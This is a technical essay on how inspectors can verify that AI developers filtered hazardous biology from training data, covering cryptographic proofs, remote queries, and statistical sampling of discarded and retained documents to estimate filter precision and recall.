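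Proving a computation takes far longer than running it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, attribute this to how proofs represent a model. The prover replaces the short numbers that AI chips handle well with numbers of 31 to 256 bits and must commit to every intermediate value. The resulting data can be much larger than the model.

The table combines the BERT figure from *ZKTorch* with rates that Xia and colleagues collected for other systems. They warn that the rates are not directly comparable, because the hardware and security levels differ.

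| Proving system | Model | Parameters | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | BERT | 110 million | 880 seconds for a single token |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 124 million | 174 tokens per minute |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 86 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second |

Xia and colleagues also tested DeepProve themselves. With Gemma 3, it took 270 seconds for 64 tokens, about six times as long per token as in the table, though they used different hardware and a short input. Memory was another limit because the host computer needed 60 gigabytes for 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024.

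Documents in the main phase of *Deep Ignorance* averaged about 1,220 tokens. At 86 tokens per minute, a proof for one document would take 14 minutes, and proofs for the 34.5 million flagged documents would take one machine about 930 years. The earlier estimate of 65 years assumed a minute per document, which was optimistic for that kind of prover. If the Attestable rate carried over to the classifier, the same job would take one H100 about 25 years, or 80 H100s less than four months. The classifier is also far smaller than Gemma 4, so it might run faster still.

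Proofs for a random sample are already feasible. At DeepProve's slower rate, 3,000 average documents would take one machine about a month, or 30 machines about a day. A developer that refused to disclose even a sample might accept this method, because the inspector could check the classifier's results without reading any of the text.

If the inspector is allowed to see the text, re-running the filter is simpler than using a proof. In a test of one layer of a language model, *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports that producing a proof took 40.9 seconds and checking it took 0.21 seconds. Repeating the calculation directly took 0.09 seconds.

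Some methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the model's internal values, and the checker then verifies the calculations along a random path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof by another system took 388 seconds. Allen and colleagues explain that this kind of check can detect the use of a different model, but that protecting against a prover who fabricates the internal values is still an open problem. A developer trying to get a prohibited document past the filter would have a reason to fabricate those values.

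### Sending the filter to private data

The trial by OpenMined and EleutherAI instead protected confidentiality with PySyft, which runs code on data that the code's author cannot see. The outside evaluator used it to search EleutherAI's private training set, which combined public web text and instruction data with a private collection from the UK's AI Security Institute. That collection was rich in material on the three chosen biological agents.

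The evaluator searched with a standard formula called TF-IDF, which gives a document a high score if it often uses a word that is rare in the collection as a whole. The results varied widely:

| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

OpenMined thinks "subtilis" did best because people write that name in fewer ways. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents. OpenMined could calculate these figures only because it knew which documents in the set were relevant. It advises evaluators to measure a method's performance before using it on hidden data.

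An inspector could use the same arrangement to send the agreed filter and a comparison program to the developer. The program would run the filter on the recorded documents and return only the number of results that differ from the log. It would not need its own method of finding hazards, so the low recall of the TF-IDF search would not matter.

The developer could run the query on other data, a weakness that OpenMined left for future work and that would matter a great deal here. Commitments can partly solve this. If the program also computed the Merkle root of the data it read, actually running it on the wrong data would give the wrong root. But a developer that controlled the computer could skip the program and report the expected root and no mismatches. The inspector would still need to sample some documents, obtain a proof, or have secure hardware attest that the program ran. OpenMined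 has since used secure hardware in a test of a Gemini model, described in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, a method that would combine remote queries with proofs. The developer commits to its dataset and model, and an auditor can later ask for the result of any function run on the committed files, with a proof that the result is correct. In principle, that function could be the whole filter.

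### Documents outside the inventory

All these methods check only the documents that the developer committed to. If it bought a batch of scanned journals and never entered them in the inventory, the counts would still balance, every re-run would match and every proof would be valid. Purchase contracts or web crawler logs might reveal the missing batch, but a developer could hide those too. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) similarly point out in *ZKPROV* that proofs of a model's output give no assurance about its training data. To find out whether the developer trained on the missing journals, an inspector needs evidence from the training run, such as a proof of training or the method in *Training Witnesses* (2026), which aims to show that a developer did not use particular data.

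## Sampling the discarded documents

To judge how well the filter itself works, experts have to read some of the documents it removed and some of those it kept. The removed documents are the easier place to start, because hazardous text should be much more common among them.

### What the filter removed, and from where

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filter's precision on the training corpus, because labelling enough of it would have taken a huge amount of work. They read a few randomly chosen discarded documents from each source in the second training phase. Some were biomedical papers, as intended. Others included a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a forum question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The classifier had checked all of these and still removed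 them. The researchers concluded that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

Reading discarded documents can also show what triggers a filter. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) did this for C4, a web corpus whose makers had excluded every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The researchers grouped the excluded pages by topic and tested whether the list disproportionately removed pages that mentioned minorities or used non-white dialects of English. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined sentences that at least one of four filters for offensive text had flagged. Among these, a list of sexual vocabulary had flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A biology filter could similarly discard most writing about West Africa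 because so much of it mentions Ebola.

An inspector can learn a good deal from the counts alone, before anyone reads a document. The figures in this table are invented.

| Source | Incoming | Discarded | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 800,000 | 67,000 | 8.4% |
| English forum posts | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4.0% |
| Russian web pages | 80,000 | 16 | 0.02% |
| Scanned journals | 20,000 | 0 | 0% |

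Scientific journals should have one of the highest removal rates, so the zero suggests that they were not put through the filter. The Russian pages may have been filtered correctly, since an English word list will find almost nothing in them. That would be a fault in the filter, not a breach. Foreign-language text can also raise the removal rate. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English and suspect this made it remove harmless translation exercises.

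If a language is also missing from the incoming data, there may be an innocent reason. For example, *MADLAD-400* (2023) reports dropping 79 of 498 languages from its multilingual dataset after a review of text quality.

### Why a high removal rate proves little

A developer that discarded 8.4% of its documents at random would match the overall removal rate of the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, but it would catch only about 8.4% of the hazardous documents. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found a similar problem in some filters that researchers have used to clean training data. Those that kept text resembling a high-quality collection, such as Wikipedia, removed between 11.2% and 44.6% of the content but left in most of the toxic text.

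The removal rate is more useful as a consistency check. The parties could run the agreed filter on a public corpus and record the removal rate for each kind of text. If a developer then reported removing 2% of English web pages, against a reference rate of 8.4%, the inspector would ask why. The supplier might have already removed some of the material, or part of the filter might have failed. A matching rate is weak evidence that the filter worked, because a developer could raise a low rate by adding a few million harmless pages that the filter would remove, such as sports news that mentions the pandemic.

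### Estimating precision and the number caught

Suppose an inspector draws 2,000 discarded documents at random and experts judge 100 of them hazardous. The estimated precision, p, is 100/2,000, or 5%. For a sample of n documents, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here the margin of error is just under one percentage point, so the true precision is probably between 4% and 6%. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of discarded documents. Halving it would take a sample four times as large.

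Multiplying the precision by the number of discards gives the number of hazardous documents caught. For the 34.5 million discards in the main phase of *Deep Ignorance*, this gives the same 1.73 million as the earlier example, with a range of roughly 1.4 million to 2.1 million. The earlier figure relied on an assumption, which a sample like this would replace with a measurement.

The inspector needs this number because recall compares the documents caught with those missed:

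recall = caught / (caught + missed)

Suppose a separate sample of retained documents gives an estimate of 200,000 hazardous documents that the filter missed. This sample has to be much larger than the sample of discarded documents because hazards are so rare among retained ones. With 1.73 million caught, recall is about 90%. If the filter had caught only 200,000, the same number of misses would mean a recall of 50%. In this example, the margin of error on precision moves recall only between about 87% and 91%, assuming the number of misses is exact.

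Expert errors can matter more than random sampling error. If the experts miss a tenth of the 100 hazardous documents and mislabel 2% of the 1,900 harmless ones as hazardous, they will report 90 + 38 = 128 hazardous documents. The estimate rises to 6.4%, which is outside the margin, and a larger sample would not correct this error.

Reviewers will probably disagree about some documents. Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences, and the students agreed 85% of the time. Their kappa score was only 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Virologists working from a written definition might do better, but if they also agreed 85% of the time, they would dispute 300 documents in a sample of 2,000, three times the number of hazardous ones in the example. The agreement should therefore require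 two independent readings of each document and a third expert to settle disputes, and the inspector should publish the estimate with and without the disputed documents.

The same study also shows why the sample has to be random. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they reviewed, which gives a precision of 11.5% for that sample. This figure does not apply to everything the filters flagged, because the researchers deliberately picked more of the sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. An inspector may sample some sources more heavily than others if they estimate each source separately, multiply each estimate by that source's number of discards, and add the results.

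The classifier's scores offer a rough cross-check. In the main phase of *Deep Ignorance*, about one in nine of the documents flagged by the word list scored above 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B had judged about the same share of flagged web pages to contain the targeted material. The classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels, so the two results are not independent and their agreement is weaker evidence.

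A developer could also inflate its recall by adding hazardous papers that the filter is certain to catch. In the example, a million extra copies of such papers would raise the number caught to 2.73 million and the apparent recall from 90% to 93%, although the filter would miss as much as before. Counting each distinct text once would prevent the simplest version of this.

### Who keeps the removed documents

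The filter's discards concentrate the hazardous material that the agreement is meant to contain. In the worked example, about one in 20 discards is hazardous, compared with about one in 200 documents in the whole corpus. A thief who also had the log of scores could sort the discards by score and read the highest-scoring ones first, so the log needs the same protection as the text. At about four bytes per token, all 34.5 million discarded documents would take up around 170 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

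O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the removed documents "in an abundance of caution", even though they had worked only with harmless proxy material. Their main source corpus is public, so a determined outsider could probably rebuild much of the set, but would have to repeat the filtering to do so.

That sorting may be more useful to an attacker than it was in 2025. O'Brien (2026) warns that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can train them further on relevant data or put that data in the prompt. He had earlier played down the danger from prompting, but now thinks he underestimated how much a capable AI agent can help even someone who knows the subject.

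The parties could keep the whole set under seal, keep only hashes and a sealed sample, or destroy it after inspection.

| Arrangement | What an inspector could still check later | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set under seal | Any document; any source or language; precision under a new definition; the verdicts of a new filter | Whether anyone made an unrecorded copy |
| Hashes and a sealed sample | The counts; the experts' judgements on the sample; whether a document that someone produces was in the set | How a new filter would treat the rest; small sources that the sample barely covers |
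| Destruction after inspection | The inspector's report and any surviving logs | Almost any dispute about the documents; whether every copy is gone |

If the parties keep only hashes, a later inspector will need the random strings that the developer added before hashing to confirm a match. The parties should therefore seal those strings too, separately from the hashes. They should also select the sample before the developer deletes anything, using the joint random draw described earlier, so that the developer cannot choose which documents survive.

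Destroying the discarded documents is the safest option against theft but the worst for later checks. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual language models, states that the developers did not keep the original raw data. The filtering software is open to inspection, but nobody can rerun it on that data. Downloading the pages again would only partly solve this, because websites change and disappear.

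It seems best to retain the discarded documents in two stages. Until the inspection of the finished model is over, the developer would keep the whole set encrypted under a key split between developer and inspector, so that neither can decrypt it alone. After that, the developer would keep only hashes and a sealed sample. The parties could then no longer test a new filter on the old discards, so they should test any pending filter proposals before the set is reduced.

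### Suppressing knowledge with removed documents

A discarded document may still reach a model later. In DETER, the suppression method described earlier, Glarou and Jaggi took the text for suppression from the documents their filter had removed. They used a classifier to rank the documents in a web corpus by medical content, then removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. They set aside the highest-ranked 5% of the corpus for suppression. The model trained normally on the remaining 80%, with one suppression step on the set-aside documents after every 50 steps. The suppression step used gradient ascent, which adjusts the parameters in the opposite direction from ordinary training.

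At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered model's predictions, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. The ratio was only 3 for the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, so the method may become more useful at larger sizes. General performance hardly declined, though performance in biology declined somewhat more than under filtering alone.

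The protection was still weak in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are roughly the length of 20 novels and about 0.01% of what the model was pretrained on. In a longer attack, the suppressed model lost its advantage on medical questions over a model trained with token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and did not test a truly hazardous subject.

The method creates two problems for an inspector. First, suppression depends on a minus sign in the training program. If the developer left it out, by accident or otherwise, the model would learn from the most hazardous documents in the corpus. Second, the classifier's false positives do more harm than they would under filtering alone, because the program trains the model against harmless text instead of just leaving it out. The inspector should therefore estimate precision separately for the documents used in suppression.

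### Models that learn from removed documents

A developer can test whether filtering worked by training a comparison model without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues did this and released the unfiltered model, which was weaker than existing open models. The comparison is riskier with a leading model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot removed data related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. Such a comparison is useful evidence about a filter, but to get it the developer has to build a model with the unwanted skill.

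Other developers may want to keep the knowledge available to trusted users. O'Brien has proposed training one model on filtered data and then making two versions of it. Almost everyone would get the general version. The developer would train the other version further on the removed documents and offer it only to registered users, such as biologists.

AE Studio and Anthropic tested a method called GRAM for getting both versions from a single run. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the method, which works much like gradient masking but gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. Four subjects gave 16 possible combinations of kept and deleted modules, and deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models. According to *Modular Pretraining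 Enables Access Control* (2026), the data's label determines which module learns from it. The inspector would therefore still have to check the labels.

Rewriting removed text does not make it safe to reuse. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to insert errors into papers close to bioweapons research, hoping to teach their filtered models false biology. Training on the altered papers often raised the models' scores on dangerous-biology questions. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to exploit cues in the test, so the higher scores may not reflect real knowledge, but the altered papers did not make the models more ignorant either.

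An agreement that only required developers to "remove" hazardous documents would leave all these uses unregulated. It could instead set terms for each one.

| Use of removed documents | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Training a better hazard classifier | Permit on secured machines |
| Suppression | Permit with an approved program; log every document and step |
| Comparison model | Permit below a set size; forbid release; set a date for deletion |
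| Removable modules | Permit only if the parties accept that a knowledgeable copy will exist; log each deletion and each copy kept |
| Restricted model | Forbid, or license with rules on users and the security of the weights |
| Rewritten documents | Treat as new documents and run the filter on them again |

The developer should log each withdrawal from the sealed set on the day it happens, recording the documents' hashes, the purpose, the person responsible and the model that received the documents. It should commit to the log in the same way it commits to the filter's verdicts. If the inspector later finds a removed document in a training run's records, they can check the log to see whether the developer had declared that use.

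## Sampling the retained documents

Hazardous documents that a filter misses stay in the retained set, where nearly everything else is harmless. Lawyers face a similar problem when a company has to hand over all relevant emails in a lawsuit and uses search terms or a trained classifier to find them. To check for missed emails, they have people read a random sample of the documents set aside as irrelevant.

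### The elusion test

Lawyers call this check an elusion test and call the documents set aside the null set. The law firm Sidley explains that the null set combines documents that matched no search term with those that matched one but that reviewers judged irrelevant. The retained set of a two-stage filter likewise combines documents that the word list did not flag with those that it flagged but the classifier approved.

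The result is the elusion rate, in this case the share of the null set that is relevant.

In a patent dispute over cooling fans worn around the neck, Deal Genius had a null set of 590,706 documents. According to the decision published by FindLaw, its sample contained 2,397 of them, and two were relevant. That is an elusion rate of 0.08%, or about 490 missed documents in the whole null set. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60 missed documents to about 1,780.

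The law firm Hunton describes a ruling closer to the inspector's position, because the parties had agreed on the search terms beforehand. The court found an elusion test a reasonable and proportionate way to check what those terms had missed. Any relevant document in the sample would go to the other side, which could then ask for a further search. A filter agreement could likewise treat hazardous documents found in the sample as grounds for looking further. The inspector should first re-run the agreed filter on the sample, so that nobody mistakes a compliance failure for a classifier miss.

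### What a sample with no finds can show

If experts read n randomly chosen retained documents and find none hazardous, the inspector can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n, as with a clean set of re-runs. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody suffered a particular side effect, and warns against concluding from such a trial that the drug cannot cause that effect. The rule also works for subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, but the limit can be much higher than the true rate. If experts read only 300 documents in Portuguese and find nothing hazardous, the limit is 1%, even if the corpus has no hazardous Portuguese text.

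If experts read 10,000 of the 375 million documents that the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* retained and found no hazardous ones, the elusion rate would probably be below 0.03%, which still allows up to 112,500 misses. If the filter caught 1.73 million hazardous documents, as in the running example, that many misses would put its recall at 94%.

In the same example, a filter with 98% recall misses about 35,000 hazardous documents, or one in 10,700 of the retained documents. Experts would have to read about 32,000 retained documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one hazardous one. The table gives the chance that a sample contains no hazardous documents.

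| Documents read | If recall is 98% | If recall is 90% | If recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 | 96% | 82% | 17% |
| 2,400 | 80% | 29% | Under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 32,000 | 5% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Lawyers often use the two smallest sizes because these sizes estimate a simple proportion to within five and two percentage points respectively. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that the margin of error for recall is several times larger, so a sample of this size may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. The table shows that if a filter let half the hazardous documents through, a sample of 385 would reveal nothing wrong about one time in six.

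A sample of 10,000 documents is large enough for a rough decision. The experts should expect to find about one hazardous document if the filter's recall is 98% and about five if it is 90%. If the agreement let a filter pass with two or fewer, the experts would wrongly reject a filter with 98% recall about 7% of the time and wrongly accept one with 90% recall about 12% of the time.

Those error rates assume a single test. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, criticise a common routine in which reviewers keep searching and drawing new samples until one contains no relevant documents, because it tends to end on a lucky draw. If a filter has 90% recall, an inspector has a 29% chance of finding nothing in a sample of 2,400 documents, but if the developer may try three times, the chance of at least one clean sample rises to 65%. This can happen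 without any intent to cheat, if the developer makes a small, ineffective change after each failure. The agreement should therefore fix the number of attempts and the sample size in advance, and the inspector should report every result.

### Estimating recall from both samples

Recall depends on how many hazardous documents the filter caught as well as how many it missed, so the inspector cannot calculate it from the elusion rate alone. The inspector estimates the number caught from the discarded sample, as before, and estimates the number missed by multiplying the number of retained documents by the hazardous share of the retained sample.

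Suppose experts read 10,000 retained documents in addition to the earlier sample of 2,000 discarded documents, 100 of which were hazardous. The intervals below use the method Webber recommends in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which accounts for sampling error in both samples.

| Hazardous finds among 10,000 retained | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
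| 0 | 0 | 100% | 95% to 100% |
| 1 | 37,500 | 98% | 91% to 99.8% |
| 5 | 187,500 | 90% | 80% to 96% |

Nearly all this uncertainty comes from the retained sample. With only one find in that sample, the interval would hardly change even if the inspector knew the exact number caught. Webber found that reading about 20% of the sample from the retrieved documents and 80% from the rest gave an interval reasonably close to the narrowest possible across a range of cases, though this split makes precision harder to estimate. In this example, about 17% of the readings go to the caught documents and 83% to the retained ones.

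The first row of the table shows why an agreement should not rely on the estimate alone. If the experts find no misses, the estimated recall is 100%, however few documents they have read. As Webber points out, this gives people who evaluate their own system an incentive to take a small sample, which is less likely to contain a miss. If the agreement instead required the lower end of the interval to exceed a target, a small sample would make the target harder for the developer to meet.

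The usual textbook formula for the interval is unreliable when finds are rare. In one search competition, it gave a team an upper limit of 107% recall. The recall estimate can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, the true recall was 25%, but repeated samples of 100 documents from each side gave an average estimate of 31%.

### Reader error

Even a low rate of false alarms can badly distort estimates from a retained sample, because the sample contains so few real hazards. If readers wrongly label one in every 1,000 harmless documents as hazardous, they would report about ten false finds and one real one in a sample of 10,000. The inspector would then estimate that the filter missed about 410,000 hazardous documents instead of 35,000, and that its recall was 81% instead of 98%.

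Second readings help a great deal and take little work, since only the 11 reported finds need one. But the inspector cannot assume that the second reader will also be wrong only once in 1,000 times, because the documents that misled the first reader are likely to be hard cases. If the second reader rejects nine of the ten false finds, one false find remains beside the real one, and the estimated number of misses is still twice what it should be. A panel of specialists should therefore discuss every find that the second reader confirms. With so few finds, the inspector can also describe each one in a confidential report, so that the parties can see how much the estimate depends on a disputed case.

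The choice of readers can matter more than their number. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) compared ordinary legal reviewers with a subject expert. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers had accepted. They agreed on only about a third of the documents that either had called relevant. These figures are a reason not to let general readers make the final decisions, although relevance to a lawsuit may be vaguer than a good definition of hazardous biology.

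Readers who know that every document in front of them passed the filter may also expect the documents to be harmless. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* argues that no limit can be put on the error when reviewers know or can guess the earlier verdict. To hide the filter's verdict, the inspector can mix retained and discarded documents and remove the scores. Lewis and colleagues assume that the people who judge the sample did not carry out the main review.

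Overlooked hazards distort the estimate less than false alarms. If readers overlook a tenth of the hazardous documents, the estimated number that the filter missed falls by only a tenth. Rereading the reported finds cannot correct this error, because nobody reported the overlooked documents. The inspector can measure the error rate by mixing known hazardous documents into the sample. If readers catch 45 of 50, the inspector divides the estimate by 0.9. The planted documents may also keep readers alert, who could otherwise go weeks without seeing a hazardous document.

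### Stratified sampling

Experts will find more hazardous documents if they read more of the documents likely to be hazardous. The inspector can arrange this through stratified sampling, which divides the retained documents into groups, or strata, and samples each at its own rate. The inspector then adds up the estimates from the strata, as with the sources of discarded documents.

Source and language make useful strata because a filter can fail almost completely in a single source or language. Classifier scores are useful too, but the retained documents in the running example have none because the strong filter uses only the word list. The inspector could run the classifier over all 375 million retained documents, about 11 times as many as the word list flagged.

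The strata in this table are invented, but their misses add up to the 35,000 in the running example. The inspector would not know the numbers in the third column.

| Stratum | Retained documents | Hazardous documents | Documents read | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores just below the threshold | 1 million | 20,000 | 3,000 | 60 |
| Low scores; scientific sources or languages other than English | 24 million | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1.7 |
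| Low scores; everything else | 350 million | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0.04 |

The experts would expect to find about 62 misses by reading 10,000 documents, compared with one in a simple random sample of the same size. The estimate for the first stratum is good, at 20,000 misses give or take 5,000. The misses found there also show which kinds of text the filter nearly caught, which would help in designing a better version.

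The experts will almost certainly find no misses in the last stratum, which is large and low-scoring. By the rule of three, 3,000 readings there without a find still leave an upper limit of 350,000 misses. That is ten times the true total for the whole corpus, and a worse limit than the 112,500 from a simple random sample with no finds. Moving 6,000 readings from the other strata to this one would lower its limit to about 117,000. The inspector therefore has to choose between a better estimate of the misses with intermediate scores and a tighter limit on those with low scores. For an agreement about safety, the inspector should give most of the readings to the low-scoring stratum, even though the experts will find the work dull and apparently fruitless.

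Social media companies use similar methods to estimate how much prohibited content their users see. Meta samples more heavily in parts of its service where violations are more common, and acknowledges that measuring very rare violations requires very large samples.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives every document its own chance of selection, without dividing the corpus into groups. The inspector might make a document with a high classifier score 50 times as likely to be drawn as it would be in a simple random sample. To keep the estimate fair, such a document then counts for only one fiftieth as much. In general, if p is a document's chance in a simple random draw and q its actual chance, its weight is:

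w = p / q

The estimated elusion rate is the total weight of the hazardous documents found, divided by the number of documents drawn. In a sample of 10,000 from 375 million, a hazardous document with a weight of 1 stands for 37,500 misses, and one with a weight of 1/50 stands for 750.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020, *Needle in a Haystack*) show why importance sampling can save so much work. With simple random sampling, the number of labels needed to estimate recall to a given accuracy is inversely proportional to how common the hazards are, so if hazards are ten times rarer, experts have to read ten times as many documents. They developed a version of importance sampling that updates the selection chances after each batch of labels, and compared several methods on seven datasets. On one where the rare class made up about one item in 1,000, simple random sampling and stratified sampling with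 each stratum represented in proportion to its size both had at least ten times the mean squared error of importance sampling. When the original classifier's scores were already accurate, updating the chances added little.

The method requires that every document that might be hazardous have some chance of selection. If the inspector never draws documents with low scores, the estimate leaves out all the hazards among them, and no weighting can correct for the omission. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing the two kinds of sampling, so that a fixed share of the draws is made without regard to the scores.

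Suppose half of the 10,000 draws are made without using the scores. A hazardous document with a very low score then has a weight of about 2, so finding one would add 75,000 to the estimated misses. If only one draw in 100 were made this way, the weight would be about 100 and finding one would add 3.75 million. Most samples would contain no such document and would look precise, while an occasional sample would give a figure that is far too high. The inspector should therefore report how many low-scoring documents the experts read, along with the estimate.

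Pinterest runs a system of this kind every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how risk scores from Pinterest's enforcement models guide the sampling, without serving as labels or excluding any content from selection. A language model labels the sampled content, and Pinterest monitors the quality of those labels. The weighting keeps the estimates comparable when Pinterest changes its enforcement thresholds. Estimates under a filter agreement would need the same property so that recall could be compared before and after an update.

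### Nominations from a second classifier

The inspector can also run a different classifier over the retained documents and have experts read only the ones it scores highest. If experts read 2,000 documents and confirm that 300 are hazardous, the agreed filter missed at least 300. This can expose a bad filter without much expert reading. Finding few hazardous documents wouldn't show that the filter is good, though, because a classifier with the same weaknesses would also give low scores to the documents the filter missed.

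*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) used this approach to look for personal information in 0.1% of a huge collection of images and captions from the web. Automatic tools flagged items and people checked them. The audit found a lot of personal information but, by the paper's own account, will have missed any that the tools do not recognise.

Running two additional classifiers on the retained documents allows a rough estimate of how many hazardous documents both have missed. Biologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked animals in a second. Suppose experts confirm 400 hazardous documents among those flagged by one classifier and 300 among those flagged by the other, with 120 appearing in both groups. If the classifiers work independently, the estimated total is 400 × 300 / 120, or 1,000. Together they found 580, so about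 420 remain. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to decide when a document review can stop. Hazard classifiers often learn from similar papers and labels, so their independence is doubtful. If they tend to find the same documents, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

*No Safe Dose*, a study of image generators, includes a large check of this kind. A classifier called LlavaGuard had labelled 7.94 million images, about 96,000 of them as unsafe and 7.85 million as safe. The researchers then ran three other safety classifiers on the images labelled safe. LlavaGuard's apparent misses and apparent recall both depend on how many of the three must agree that an image is unsafe. The table calculates recall on the generous assumption that all 96,000 images LlavaGuard labelled unsafe really were.

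| An image counts as a miss if | Share of the passed images | Apparent misses | Apparent recall of LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three call it unsafe | 0.1% | 7,850 | 92% |
| At least two call it unsafe | 1.0% | 78,500 | 55% |
| At least one calls it unsafe | 14.7% | 1.15 million | 8% |

The researchers wanted to check whether missed images could explain the model's unsafe output, and they judged 1.0% far too little to do so. They were not trying to measure recall. For an inspector, however, the important result is the spread from 8% to 92%. The four classifiers differ in strictness and in their definitions of unsafe content, so many of the 1.15 million images may be acceptable under LlavaGuard's policy. No human panel reviewed a random sample to check. Agreement between classifiers can suggest where to look, but estimating recall from the apparent misses requires experts to judge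 the images under the agreed definition.

### Hazards with low scores from every classifier

The forum post from the first example, full of in-house abbreviations, could get a low score from every classifier. Stratifying by score would then put it among the 350 million lowest-scoring documents, importance sampling would rarely select it, and a second classifier would not flag it. Reviewers would probably find it only if they drew it at random and someone who understood the abbreviations read it.

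Suppose that the 5,000 hazardous documents in the last stratum of the earlier table are all of this kind. They make up one in 70,000 documents in the stratum, so experts would have to read about 210,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding one. Even then, a virologist who has never worked in that laboratory might not recognise it. Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves a dangerous skill without containing knowledge of the subject. Human readers, too, will mark such text as harmless if they follow the definition of the hazard.

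Before drawing the sample, engineers might reduce this blind spot by asking specialists how people in their field write informally, then putting the sources where such writing appears, such as hobby forums and archived mailing lists, in a separate stratum. If that stratum had two million documents and 1,000 of the hidden hazards, one document in 2,000 would be hazardous, and reading 6,000 documents would probably be enough to find one. This depends on guessing the right sources, and nobody can check the guess from the classifier scores.

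### Planted test documents

The parties can also add known hazardous documents to the incoming data and count how many the filter removes. This tests the whole process under working conditions, including text extraction and the code that removes flagged documents. The inspector can then sort any that get through into compliance failures and classifier misses.

The number of planted documents can be fairly small. By the calculations of Lewis and colleagues, any of the following results would show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%:

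- 14 documents, all caught;
- 22 documents, with one missed;
- 50 documents, with five missed;
- 457 documents, with 77 missed.

With only 14 documents, a single labelling mistake could make a good filter fail the test. The larger tests allow for some mistakes and are less likely to fail a filter whose recall is only slightly above the target.

As with any recall test, these guarantees hold only for the kind of document tested. Documents written by a language model may be easier to catch than real ones, a problem Chen and colleagues had with their synthetic test. Rewording real documents that earlier filters missed would make the test harder, though a new filter trained on those misses would have an advantage on it.

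Sampling the incoming data before the filter runs can provide a proper random set of hazardous documents. In the running example, about one incoming document in 233 is hazardous, so finding 14 would mean reading about 3,300 documents. Showing 98% recall would require finding 149, all of them caught by the filter, which would mean reading about 35,000. That is slightly more than the 32,000 needed for a clean retained sample to support the same claim, but it does not require a separate estimate of the number caught. Both tests allow no misses, so either would often fail a good filter.

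The developer must not be able to recognise planted documents by their format or date of arrival, so the inspector should feed them in through ordinary sources. The inspector should lodge a commitment to the list of planted documents before the test. Afterwards, the developer must remove any that passed the filter, or the inspection itself will have put hazardous text into the training data. Harmless papers on closely related biology are safer for routine tests. The inspector should use truly hazardous documents only on a copy of the filter on an isolated machine.

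### Cost and access

If an expert needs one minute per document on average, 32,000 readings take about 530 hours, or three months of full-time work for one person. At an assumed 100 dollars an hour, they cost 53,000 dollars. The search for hazards that every classifier scores low needs 210,000 readings, which would take 3,500 hours and cost 350,000 dollars. That would be out of proportion for a project the size of O'Brien and colleagues', who spent 476,000 dollars on computing for all their pretraining runs, but a leading developer could afford it.

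The amount of reading required grows with the corpus only if the parties want to limit the absolute number of missed documents. At the same elusion rate, a corpus ten times as large contains ten times as many missed documents.

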